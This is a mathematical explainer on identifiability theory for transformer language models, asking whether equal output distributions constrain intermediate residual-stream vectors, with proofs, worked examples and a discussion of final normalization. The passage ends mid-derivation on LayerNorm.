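# Whether identifiable final embeddings constrain the earlier layers of a residual network

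## The question, the residual stream and the meaning of identifiability

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Identifiability theory, a part of statistics, studies how much such probabilities determine about the model that produced them. According to one of its theorems, if two language models give the same next-token probabilities on every text, then, under a mild condition, the last vectors they compute before the prediction differ only by an invertible linear map. In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, that last vector comes from a running total to which each of dozens of layers adds a vector. The question is whether a constraint on the final total also constrains the earlier partial totals and the vector each layer adds.

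The answer matters in practice because engineers often use the vectors of an intermediate layer as features for other tasks, and interpretability researchers use them to work out how a model arrives at its predictions. If two models with equal outputs always had the same intermediate vectors up to a simple map, a finding about the intermediate layers of one model would hold in the other after applying that map. Otherwise, the finding could be specific to one set of weights.

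### The residual stream

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one in a table. This token embedding, x_0, has d entries, where d runs from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones. A series of blocks then changes the vector at each position. An attention block moves information between positions, so that its output at one token depends on the vectors at that token and at the tokens before it. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) multiplies the vector at a single position by matrices, with a nonlinear function in between. Attention and MLP blocks alternate. Each block takes a normalized copy of the current vector, rescaled to a standard length, computes an output from it, and adds that output to the original:

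x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + c_{ℓ+1}, where c_{ℓ+1} = Block_{ℓ+1}(Norm(x_ℓ))

The added vector c_{ℓ+1} is the layer contribution of that block. (An attention block also takes in the normalized vectors at earlier positions, which the formula leaves out.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the vector x_ℓ the name residual stream. Written out in full, the stream after the last block is

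x_L = x_0 + c_1 + c_2 + … + c_L

Papers usually count an attention block and the MLP block after it as one layer. The index ℓ counts them separately, so GPT-3, with its 96 layers, has L = 192.

Three steps lead from x_L to a prediction. The model normalizes x_L once more, which gives the final embedding f(x) = Norm(x_L). It takes the dot product of f(x) with a stored vector g(y), the unembedding of token y, and this number is the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

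p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_{y′} exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here x is the input text, and x_ℓ is the stream vector the model computes from x after ℓ blocks. Primes mark a second model, as in x′_ℓ, f′ and g′. The same equations appear in different notation in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (2026).

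This arrangement is called "pre-norm" because normalization comes before each block and acts only on the copy. The stream stays unnormalized until the end, which makes the plain sum exact. According to *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), most current decoders (models that predict text from left to right) follow this pattern.

Some recent large models do not use the standard residual stream, which adds every earlier output with a weight of 1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on two open models, describes a stream of several parallel vectors. At every layer, the model computes a matrix from the current stream and uses it to mix these vectors, so an early contribution passes through a product of matrices before it reaches the end. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the fixed weight of 1 with learned weights. In the notation of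 Raschka's explainer of the same title, the input to a block changes from Σ v_i to Σ α_i v_i, where v_0 is the token embedding, the other v_i are earlier outputs and the weights α_i vary with the text. Kimi built its K3 model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on this design in July 2026. Both designs still add contributions, but with weights that depend on the input, so the simple equation for x_L fails as written. Most interpretability techniques also assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to several parallel ones, according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026).

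### Identifiability

A statistical model is identifiable when two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough flips reveal it, and the model is identifiable. Suppose instead that a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever the number is above zero. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. It is about 69% both when μ = 1 and σ = 2 and when μ = 2 and σ = 4, so no number of flips can distinguish the two settings. Because only the ratio is identifiable, μ and σ are said to be identifiable "up to" a common rescaling.

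The weights of a neural network are not identifiable under the strict definition, because reordering the neurons inside a layer, together with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. Theorists therefore study representations, the vectors that a network computes for its inputs. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition. Representations are identifiable up to a class of maps if, for any two networks that solve the same training problem perfectly, some map in that class carries the vectors of one network onto the vectors of the other. They are near-identifiable if the map does so with an error of at most ε. The two most important classes are the invertible linear maps and the rigid maps (rotations, reflections and translations), which leave all distances unchanged.

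Nelson and colleagues call this agreement between networks statistical identifiability. They distinguish it from structural identifiability, where the vectors also match the hidden factors that generated the data. The argument about earlier layers needs only statistical identifiability.

Two transformers that make the same predictions need not have exactly equal vectors in their residual streams. Elhage and colleagues point out that, setting normalization aside, one can rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behavior. This changes the entries of every x_ℓ, so any constraint on x_ℓ must allow at least this kind of change.

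### When two models count as the same

Discussions of identifiability easily slide between three situations: exactly equal outputs, nearly equal outputs and similar loss.

The linear identifiability theorem requires two networks to have exactly equal outputs, meaning that p(y | x) = p′(y | x) for every text x and every token y. One can construct such a pair, for instance by rotating the stream, but independently trained models will almost never meet the condition exactly, even when they learn from the same data (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*).

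If two models' outputs are only nearly equal, whether their final embeddings are approximately linearly related depends on which measure of closeness we use. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities. This measure is too weak, because Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while no linear map brings their final embeddings close together. The same group showed in 2026 that closeness in another measure, based on the logits, does give approximately linear agreement.

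Similar loss is a much looser relation between models. A language model's loss is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually came next, and different probabilities can give the same average. Suppose a text has two tokens to predict. One model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Both products are 0.16, so the losses are identical.

These distinctions disappear in one idealized limit. If two networks could express the true probabilities and both reached the lowest possible loss on unlimited data, they would output exactly those probabilities and the theorem would apply. Real training runs stop short of that point, so evidence from trained models comes from pairs with similar loss or, at best, nearly equal outputs. A theorem about exact equality is not enough on its own to predict what such pairs will look like.

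### The argument and its weak points

With these terms in place, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If two models have the same output distribution, an invertible matrix A connects their final embeddings: f(x) = A f′(x) for every text x.
2. The last stream vector x_L is the sum of the token embedding and all the layer contributions.
3. So equal outputs also partly fix the intermediate sums x_1, …, x_{L−1} and the contributions c_1, …, c_L.

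The statement about final embeddings is a theorem that goes back to *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020). The next section gives its proof and conditions and covers the case of nearly equal outputs. The statement about the sum holds by construction in a plain pre-norm transformer. However, the theorem concerns f(x), while the sum is x_L, the vector before final normalization. The section on the final normalization layer addresses this difference. The conclusion is the most doubtful part, and the five sections after that address it, covering the arithmetic of sums, explicit pairs of networks with equal outputs, theorems for earlier layers, measurements of the path from a middle layer to the output, and comparisons of independently trained networks.

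The theorem's generality is one reason to doubt that identifiable final embeddings constrain the earlier layers. In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues note that the function f may have any number of hidden layers and that the two models need not share an architecture. A model with 10 blocks and a model with 100 can therefore satisfy the theorem together, but it does not determine which x_ℓ of the shallow model should correspond to which x′_ℓ of the deep one. Because the premise can hold however a network computes f(x), it cannot by itself determine that computation. Any constraint on the middle layers must come from a further assumption, such as a shared architecture or a limit on what the later blocks can do.

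Another difficulty is that later layers can cancel what earlier layers wrote. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and attention heads perform "memory management", clearing part of the stream by adding the negative of what an earlier layer put there. The two contributions then sum to zero, so we cannot recover them from x_L, however large they were.

Hyvärinen and colleagues raised the general question in a 2023 review, as a topic for future research. They were studying nonlinear independent component analysis, a family of methods that recover hidden independent signals from mixtures of them, in this case with a neural network. Earlier work had shown, by induction forward from layer to layer, that some network architectures are identifiable. Hyvärinen and colleagues suggested trying to prove that if the last layer is identifiable, the layers before it are too. This would be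 useful in practice because features from intermediate layers are sometimes more useful than those from the final layer. Three years later, Nelson and colleagues wrote that the results for GPT-type models still covered only the last representation, which has a linear path to the logits. Their own theorem extends to earlier layers, provided that the later layers do not stretch or shrink distances too much.

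### What would count as a constraint

Showing that some map connects the intermediate vectors of two models is not enough, because such a map nearly always exists. If the representations are lossless, meaning that different inputs always give different vectors, each vector in one model determines the input, which in turn determines the vector in the other model. This gives a one-to-one map between the two sets of vectors, even if the models have nothing in common except their inputs.

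*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that a decoder-only transformer almost surely maps different prompts to different final vectors at the last token, so its representations are lossless. The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because the network's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random choice of weights hits with probability zero. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. It then shows that after any finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1, the probability that the two vectors coincide is still zero.

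The result extends to every layer if we consider the stream vectors at all positions together. The later blocks compute the final vector from these, so two prompts with identical vectors at every position in layer ℓ would also have identical final vectors. Including all positions matters at the bottom of the network, where x_0 at one position depends on little more than the token there.

Exceptions exist only if someone builds them in, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also doesn't cover coarse rounding of the numbers (quantization). In a test of 100,000 prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs and found no collisions. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. The threshold for a collision was 0.000001.

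A constraint on layer ℓ must therefore restrict the map to a small class. Requiring continuity is not enough, because there are finitely many prompts of bounded length and a continuous map can send any finite set of distinct points anywhere. Requiring linearity does restrict the map once the prompts far outnumber the dimensions. With d = 4,096, a linear map has about 17 million free entries, while 100,000 prompts impose about 410 million equations on them. With fewer prompts than dimensions, a perfect linear fit usually exists between any two models, so finding one is not evidence of a constraint.

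The class of maps also determines which properties carry over from one model to another. Under an invertible linear map, if a weighted sum of the entries can detect a property in one model, a weighted sum can also detect it in the other, but distances and angles may change. A rigid map also preserves distances and angles. For near-identifiability, the size of ε matters as much as the class of maps. If ε exceeds the sum of the radii of the two clouds of vectors, sliding one cloud onto the other satisfies the definition, whatever the two networks compute.

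## What a model's output distribution fixes about its final embeddings

The first premise of the argument, that f(x) = A f′(x) when two models have equal outputs, is the linear identifiability theorem. It applies to models with the same vocabulary and final embedding dimension d, if at least one satisfies the diversity condition, explained below. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved it for a broad family of models, from image classifiers to GPT-3, in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. The proof uses only linear algebra and also shows where an error enters when two models agree only approximately.

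### The proof

Take the logarithm of the softmax formula in both models. Because the probabilities are equal,

f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x) = f′(x)·g′(y) − log Z′(x)

where Z(x) is the sum in the denominator. Z(x) depends on the text but not on the token y, so it disappears when we compare two tokens. Choose one token y_0 as a reference, or pivot, and subtract its equation from the equation for y:

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y_0)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y_0))

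Each side is now the log-odds of y against the pivot, log[p(y | x) / p(y_0 | x)].

A single equation of this kind constrains f(x) in only one direction. To constrain all d directions, choose d tokens whose differences g(y_i) − g(y_0) are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. Let L′ be the matrix for the same tokens in the second model. Stacking the d equations gives

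Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x)

The columns of L are independent, so Lᵀ has an inverse, and

f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ

A depends only on the unembeddings, so the same matrix works for every text. A is also invertible. Some d texts have linearly independent final embeddings in the first model, and A maps the second model's embeddings of those texts to them. A d × d matrix whose outputs include d linearly independent vectors must be invertible.

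Substituting f(x) = A f′(x) into the pivot equation gives the matching rule for the unembeddings, g(y) − g(y_0) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹ (g′(y) − g′(y_0)). The rule covers only differences between unembeddings because adding one fixed vector to every unembedding changes all the logits for a text by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

Conversely, if A relates the embeddings and (Aᵀ)⁻¹ relates the differences of unembeddings, the two matrices cancel in the dot product and the outputs are equal. Every invertible A therefore gives a second model with the same outputs, as long as nothing else restricts f. The final normalization layer restricts f, and the next section shows when this narrows A to an orthogonal matrix.

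### An example with three tokens

Let d = 2 and let the vocabulary be the tokens a, b and c, with a as the pivot. The first model has unembeddings g(a) = (1, 0), g(b) = (2, 1) and g(c) = (1, 2). The second has g′(a) = (0, 0), g′(b) = (1, 0) and g′(c) = (0, 1).

The differences from the pivot are (1, 1) and (0, 2) in the first model, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the second. L′ is therefore the identity matrix, and the entries of f′(x) are the log-odds of b and c against a. Inverting Lᵀ shows that if f′(x) = (u, v), then f(x) = (u − v/2, v/2). The table applies this formula to three texts.

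| Text | Probabilities of a, b, c | f′(x) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | (0.69, 0.69) | (0.35, 0.35) |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | (0, 2.08) | (−1.04, 1.04) |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | (0.69, 0) | (0.69, 0) |

We can check the first row by computing the first model's logits, which are 0.35, 1.04 and 1.04. Their exponentials are 1.41, 2.83 and 2.83, which are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2, the same ratio as the probabilities.

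The vectors for texts 1 and 2 form an angle of 90 degrees in the first model and 45 degrees in the second. The cosine similarity of two final embeddings, a common measure of how similarly a model represents two texts, can therefore differ between models with identical outputs.

### The diversity condition

The proof relies on d tokens with linearly independent unembedding differences and d texts with linearly independent final embeddings. The diversity condition guarantees that both exist. Nielsen and colleagues' 2025 definition of the condition requires the differences between embeddings to span all d dimensions, while Nielsen and colleagues' 2026 definition requires this only of the embeddings themselves, which is enough for the proof.

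The vocabulary must contain at least d + 1 tokens. Language models easily meet this requirement. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and vectors with roughly a thousand entries. Roeder and colleagues add that randomly initialized unembeddings have dependent differences with probability zero. But a large vocabulary is not sufficient, because all the unembedding differences could lie in a smaller subspace.

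*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in which different final embeddings f(x) produce the same output distribution. Its three tokens have the unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Subtracting the first unembedding from the other two gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which span only the vertical direction. The first entry of f(x) adds the same amount to all three logits, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. For f(x) = (3, 1) the logits are 3, 4 and 2, and for f(x) = (−5, 1) they are −5, −4 and −6. Both sets of logits give probabilities of about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09.

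A second model can therefore keep the unembeddings and the second entry of f(x) while changing the first entry arbitrarily. Marconato and colleagues add a cosine wave to the first entry, which bends a straight segment of embeddings into a curve. The two models' outputs stay exactly equal, yet no linear map connects their embeddings.

### Models of different width

The counterexample suggests dividing each final embedding into a part that affects the probabilities and a part that does not. Marconato and colleagues use this division to extend the theorem to models that fail the diversity condition, and to pairs of models with different widths d and d′.

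Let F be the span of the final embeddings and G the span of the unembedding differences. Projecting G onto F gives a subspace V, the visible part of the embedding space. Projecting F onto G gives the corresponding unembedding subspace W. The log-odds depend only on the projection of f(x) onto V and the projection of g(y) − g(y_0) onto W. Marconato and colleagues call the dimension of V the model's effective complexity. In their counterexample, the effective complexity is 1, although d = 2.

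They proved that two models have equal outputs if and only if their effective complexities are equal, an invertible linear map relates the visible parts of their embeddings, and a matching one relates the visible parts of their unembeddings. The invisible parts can differ in any way. If the widths are equal and the diversity condition holds, V is the whole space and the original theorem follows.

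The effective complexity depends only on the output distribution. It equals the rank of a table of log-odds with one row for each text and one column for each token. If models of width 768 and 1,600 both satisfy the diversity condition, their tables have different ranks, so their outputs can never be exactly equal. For the outputs to be equal, 832 of the wider model's dimensions would have to have no effect on its output distribution.

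If a property of the final embeddings involves only visible directions, it holds in every model with the same output distribution or in none of them. Marconato and colleagues consider a fixed question, such as "Is this text in English?", appended to many texts. In some models, the final embedding after the question is a linear function, plus a constant, of the final embedding before it, at least in the directions that decide the answer. A linear probe on the embedding before the question can then predict the answer.

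In trained models, the invisible distortions may be small. Plots of embeddings along their directions of greatest variance regularly show parallel structure, such as similar offsets between related pairs of words. Large invisible distortions would dominate these plots and hide that structure. Marconato and colleagues conclude that something beyond equality of outputs must influence what models learn. That influence could be a choice of width that happens to satisfy the diversity condition, or a tendency of the architecture or training algorithm. If the cause is training, some of the agreement between trained networks is unrelated to the identifiability theorem.

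### Early experiments

The theorem describes exact equality, so Roeder and colleagues measured in 2020 how close trained networks came to a linear relation. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds a weighted sum of the entries of each network's vector such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The mean correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the two networks' vectors, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

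The first experiment satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design. Roeder and colleagues drew points in the plane, divided them into 18 classes by angle, and fitted a small network to these labels. They then trained two new networks, starting from different random weights, to reproduce the fitted network's predictions. The new networks had the same architecture as the fitted one, so an exact solution existed. With two-dimensional representations, the mean correlation rose to nearly its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

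The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks received the upper patch of an image and had to pick the matching lower patch from among distractors. This task was not guaranteed to have an exact solution. The linear similarity between independently trained networks increased during training, and was higher with more data and with more hidden units per layer, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

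The third experiment is the most relevant to earlier layers. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through the four published sizes of GPT-2 and compared every pair of models at the last layer and at three earlier ones. Before applying CCA, they reduced each set of vectors to its 16, 64, 256 or 768 directions of greatest variance, because noisy directions can inflate the correlations. The models' representations were much more linearly related at the last layer than at the earlier ones.

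This pattern fits the theorem but does not test it directly. The four models differ in width, so they cannot have exactly equal outputs if all of them satisfy the diversity condition. They also differ in depth, so comparing their earlier layers requires choosing which layers to pair, and a poor pairing could explain part of the lower similarity. Comparisons of retrained Pythia models, discussed in a later section, avoid both problems by keeping the architecture fixed.

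### When outputs are only nearly equal

Suppose the log-odds of the two models differ slightly. Let e(x) be the vector of differences for the d tokens used in the proof. The stacked equation becomes Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x) + e(x), and therefore

f(x) = A f′(x) + r(x), with r(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ e(x)

The error r(x) can be large because the log-odds differ a lot or because L is nearly singular. Marconato and colleagues' counterexample illustrates the second cause if the second token's unembedding is changed from (1, 1) to (1.01, 1). The differences are then (0.01, 1) and (0, −1), which span the plane, so the diversity condition holds. But raising the second token's log-odds by 0.01, which changes its odds by about 1%, moves the first entry of f(x) by 1.

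Two models can differ greatly in log-odds even when the KL divergence between them is tiny, because the divergence weights each token's difference in log-probability by the token's probability. If a token has probability 10⁻⁶ in one model and 10⁻⁹ in the other, its log-probability differs by 6.9, but its term in the KL divergence is only about 0.000007. Most tokens in a language model's vocabulary are very unlikely after any given text, so many tokens can differ this way.

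Nielsen and colleagues used such differences in 2025 to prove that a small KL divergence does not guarantee linearly related embeddings. A two-dimensional version of their construction has four tokens, whose unembeddings all have length ρ and point right, up, left and down. Each text's final embedding is closest in direction to the unembedding of its most likely next token, so the texts form four clusters.

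The second model swaps the left and down unembeddings and rotates the corresponding clusters by 90 degrees, so that each cluster moves with its token's unembedding. The right and up clusters stay where they were, so a linear map from the first model to the second would have to leave them unchanged. Vectors from these two clusters span the plane, so only the identity map does this. But the identity map does not move the left cluster, so no linear map relates the models.

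Every text keeps the same most likely token after the swap. The models differ only in the probabilities they assign to the other three tokens, which fall toward zero in both models as ρ grows. The KL divergence therefore also approaches zero, while the embeddings do not change with ρ. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the embeddings never exceeded 0.001.

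The construction shows that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in practice by repeatedly training an image classifier, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings. In one run the truck cluster lay between the automobile and ship clusters, and in another it lay between the automobile and horse clusters. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was 0.55.

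This is good evidence that similar loss does not guarantee similar embeddings. It is weaker evidence about nearly equal outputs, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.13, almost as large as the loss. Placing ten classes in a plane also forces the clusters into some order around the center, and that order can easily differ between runs. A language model has thousands of dimensions for arranging its clusters, so the experiment is little evidence of how often this happens in language models.

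### Distances that do guarantee similarity

A distance that guarantees similar embeddings has to count disagreements about unlikely tokens. The 2025 paper introduced one based on the variance of log-probabilities. For each token y, let ψ(y) be the standard deviation, over texts, of its log-odds against the pivot. The main term of the distance is the largest value, over tokens, of

sd_x [ log p(y | x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y | x)/ψ′(y) ]

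where sd_x is the standard deviation over texts. The full distance also includes a similar term for the pivot, terms with the roles of texts and tokens exchanged, and terms that compare the scales ψ and ψ′. No term weights a token by its probability, so unlikely tokens count as much as likely ones.

If this distance is at most ε, and certain matrices built from the embeddings and unembeddings are invertible, then the dissimilarity between Lᵀf(x) and L′ᵀf′(x) is at most 2dε. The dissimilarity is 0 when the two sets of vectors agree up to a rotation and a rescaling of individual coordinates. The bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires ε < 1/(2d) (about 0.00012 for d = 4,096). Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and even their two-dimensional CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it to apply.

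They also tested whether wider networks have closer output distributions under this distance. They trained networks from 20 seeds to classify points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, using three layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units. They kept only networks with more than 90% accuracy, which with six classes left 16 of 20 at the smallest width and all 20 at the largest. As width increased, the distance between output distributions decreased on average and varied less, and the embeddings became more similar. This agrees with the earlier CIFAR-10 results of Roeder and colleagues, although the representations again had only two dimensions.

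In 2026 Nielsen and colleagues proved a simpler result using the logit distance. After shifting the logits of each text so that they average zero, this distance is the root-mean-square size of the difference between the two models' logit vectors. If k is the number of tokens and σ is the smallest singular value of any matrix L that one can build from the unembeddings, then the root-mean-square size of r(x), averaged over all choices of L, is at most

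√(2d/(k − 1)) × (logit distance)/σ

The singular value σ measures how close L is to being non-invertible. If even two tokens have almost the same unembedding, σ is tiny and the bound is weak.

If every token has probability at least τ in both models, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. Since τ cannot exceed 1 divided by the number of tokens, this factor is at least 23 million for 50,000 tokens. A KL divergence of 0.001 then guarantees only that the squared logit distance is below about 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues also show that the dependence on τ cannot be improved much.

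The choice of distance also matters in distillation, where one network learns to imitate another. Nielsen and colleagues trained some student networks to minimize the KL divergence from a teacher and others to minimize differences in logits. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the KL students reached 48.0% accuracy and the logit students about 49%, but their mean canonical correlations with the teacher's embeddings were 0.515 and about 0.765, respectively. On a synthetic task where every network reached 99.9% accuracy, the correlations were 0.580 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students.

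On a dataset of bird images, linear probes on the KL students' embeddings identified attributes such as crest color only slightly better than chance, although the teacher's embeddings encoded these attributes linearly. The logit students preserved much more of this information. However, on both this dataset and the synthetic task, the logit students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the KL students did. Part of their advantage may therefore come from more successful training rather than the choice of distance alone.

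### The first premise in trained models

Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why independently trained language models would not produce exactly equal outputs, even with more data and longer training. A fixed width d limits which distributions a model can express. The softmax also gives every token a positive probability, but some sequences never occur in real text, so no model of this form can match the true distribution exactly.

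For trained models, the first premise therefore holds only up to the error r(x). In terms of the residual stream,

Norm(x_L) = A Norm(x′_L) + r(x)

Any conclusion about an earlier vector x_ℓ has to start from this equation. Working backward through the later blocks can enlarge r(x) wherever those blocks shrink differences between vectors.

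## What the final normalization layer adds and what it hides

The linear identifiability theorem applies to the final embedding f(x), which a model computes by normalizing the last stream vector x_L. Normalization narrows the possible maps between two models' final embeddings from all invertible linear maps to rotations and reflections, apart from learned scale factors. But it discards the length of x_L, so equal outputs determine less about x_L than about f(x).

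### From linear maps to rotations

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned number called its gain. If Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains and |v| is the length of a vector v, then

f(x) = Γ u(x), with u(x) = √d · x_L / |x_L|

The vector u(x) has length √d for every text. (Real models add a small constant ε inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero. The derivation ignores it at first.)

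Suppose two models with equal outputs both end in RMSNorm and have no gains equal to zero. The theorem gives Γu = AΓ′u′, and therefore

u(x) = B u′(x), with B = Γ⁻¹AΓ′

Since u and u′ both have length √d, every text satisfies both u′ᵀBᵀB u′ = d and u′ᵀu′ = d. Each equation describes a quadric, a surface defined by a quadratic equation, and the second is a sphere. If the vectors u′ that the model produces lie on no quadric other than this sphere, the two equations must be the same. Then BᵀB is the identity matrix, so B is orthogonal, meaning it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

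A two-dimensional case shows why the condition matters. Suppose a model produces only the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). A matrix that multiplies the first entry by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 sends them to (1.22, 0.71) and (1.22, −0.71). Both still have length √2, although the matrix is not orthogonal. If the model also produces (√2, 0), only orthogonal matrices preserve all three lengths.

In general, BᵀB has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, or about 8.4 million for d = 4,096, and each text gives one equation for them. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token texts, which is more than enough equations, although their number alone does not prove that they are independent. Some models also add a learned bias after the gains, which could introduce a shift between u′ and u. The same argument rules out this shift if extended to quadrics with linear terms.

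Orthogonal maps preserve dot products, so u(x)·u(z) = u′(x)·u′(z) for any two texts x and z. Under the conditions above, the angle between u(x) and u(z) is therefore the same in both models, unlike the angle between final embeddings in the earlier three-token example, which had no normalization. The angle between f(x) and f(z) can still differ between the models, because A = ΓBΓ′⁻¹ need not be orthogonal. Anyone comparing angles across models should therefore remove the gains first.

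### The ellipsoid of logits

The logits are a linear function of u, and a linear map turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, so a model's possible logits lie on an ellipsoid. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, showed that this ellipsoid identifies the model. They compared OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS, after adjusting for the models' different vocabularies and output spaces. Each output was several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it than to any other model's.

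The test distinguished the final OLMo 2 model from the checkpoint saved just before it. Two models with equal outputs would have the same ellipsoid, so this is direct evidence that even neighboring checkpoints of one training run do not exactly satisfy the theorem's premise. The result doesn't show how far apart their embeddings are, because the test detects very small differences.

Any linear map from a sphere to an ellipsoid consists of a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and a second rotation. The first rotation leaves the sphere unchanged, so the ellipsoid doesn't determine that rotation. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that outputs determine the unembedding matrix up to an orthogonal matrix. Khilar (2026) notes in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that no statistic of the logits can identify this orthogonal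 matrix, since rotating the embeddings and unembeddings together doesn't change the logits. Khilar also shows that outputs leave much of the layer below undetermined, which a later section discusses.

Carlini and colleagues' proof constructs a second transformer with the same outputs by changing the basis of the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues described for rotations. Without normalization, any invertible matrix can make this change. With RMSNorm, the proof works only for orthogonal matrices, which preserve length and so give the same result whether we apply them before or after the division. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses the same property to compress models. RMSNorm's gains generally do not commute with a rotation, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes, but Elhage and colleagues' rotation still works once we move the gains into the matrices that multiply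 the normalized vector.

Khilar also tested the effect of errors in the logits, using a toy model with d = 64. After adding random noise with standard deviation σ to the logits, Khilar could still recover the unembedding matrix up to a rotation, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.036σ. Small errors in the logits therefore weakened the result only slightly in this toy model. However, the noise was independent for each logit, whereas the differences between two trained models may be systematic.

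The result also depends on how many dimensions the model uses. Carlini and colleagues found that the logits of GPT-2 Small (d = 768) span only about 757 dimensions to numerical precision, so the diversity condition fails for this model in practice. If the embeddings have no component in the unused dimensions, the argument for B still works within the remaining subspace. If the unembedding maps those dimensions to zero, the visible part of u no longer has a fixed length, and the argument fails.

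### One step before the final embedding

The second premise of the argument describes x_L as a sum, so we need to go back from u to x_L. Each stream vector equals its normalized version multiplied by |x_L|/√d. Substituting this into u = B u′ gives

x_L = c(x) B x′_L, with c(x) = |x_L| / |x′_L|

The factor c(x) is a positive number, unlike the layer contributions c_ℓ, which are vectors. It can differ from text to text, and the outputs do not constrain it because the final normalization removes the length of the stream. No single matrix connects x_L and x′_L unless c(x) is constant or varies in a special way.

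We can show this with two texts. Let d = 2, all gains be 1, and both models use the unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Text | x_L | x′_L | u and u′ | Probabilities in both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) | 0.16, 0.36, 0.48 |
| 2 | (−3, −4) | (−6, −8) | (−0.85, −1.13) | 0.57, 0.24, 0.18 |

Suppose two networks process the same two inputs. Just before the final normalization, the first network's stream vectors are (3, 4) and (−3, −4), and the second's are (3, 4) and (−6, −8). Normalization removes the difference in length, so the final embeddings are identical. But no linear map takes the first network's stream vectors to the second's, because a linear map that sends (3, 4) to itself must also send (−3, −4) to itself. Linear identifiability is therefore already lost one operation before the final embedding.

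Such pairs also exist among complete transformers. Any model that ends in RMSNorm forms one with a copy that has an extra final MLP block whose output is its normalized input, u. An MLP can do this exactly, since ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) = v, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the new block's gains are 1, adding u to the stream lengthens the stream vector by √d without changing its direction. The final embedding therefore stays the same for every text, while the length of the last stream vector is multiplied by 1 + √d/|x_L|, which is larger for texts whose stream vector was shorter.

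Because c(x) is positive, w·x_L has the same sign as (Bᵀw)·x′_L for any vector w. A linear probe that classifies texts by this sign in one model therefore has an exact counterpart in the other. This does not hold for probes that use a nonzero threshold or predict a numerical quantity.

LayerNorm hides more than RMSNorm does, because it first subtracts the mean of the entries. If **1** is the vector whose entries all equal 1, and m(x) and m′(x) are the two means, then

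x_L − m(x)**1** = c(x) B (x′_L − m′(x)**1**)

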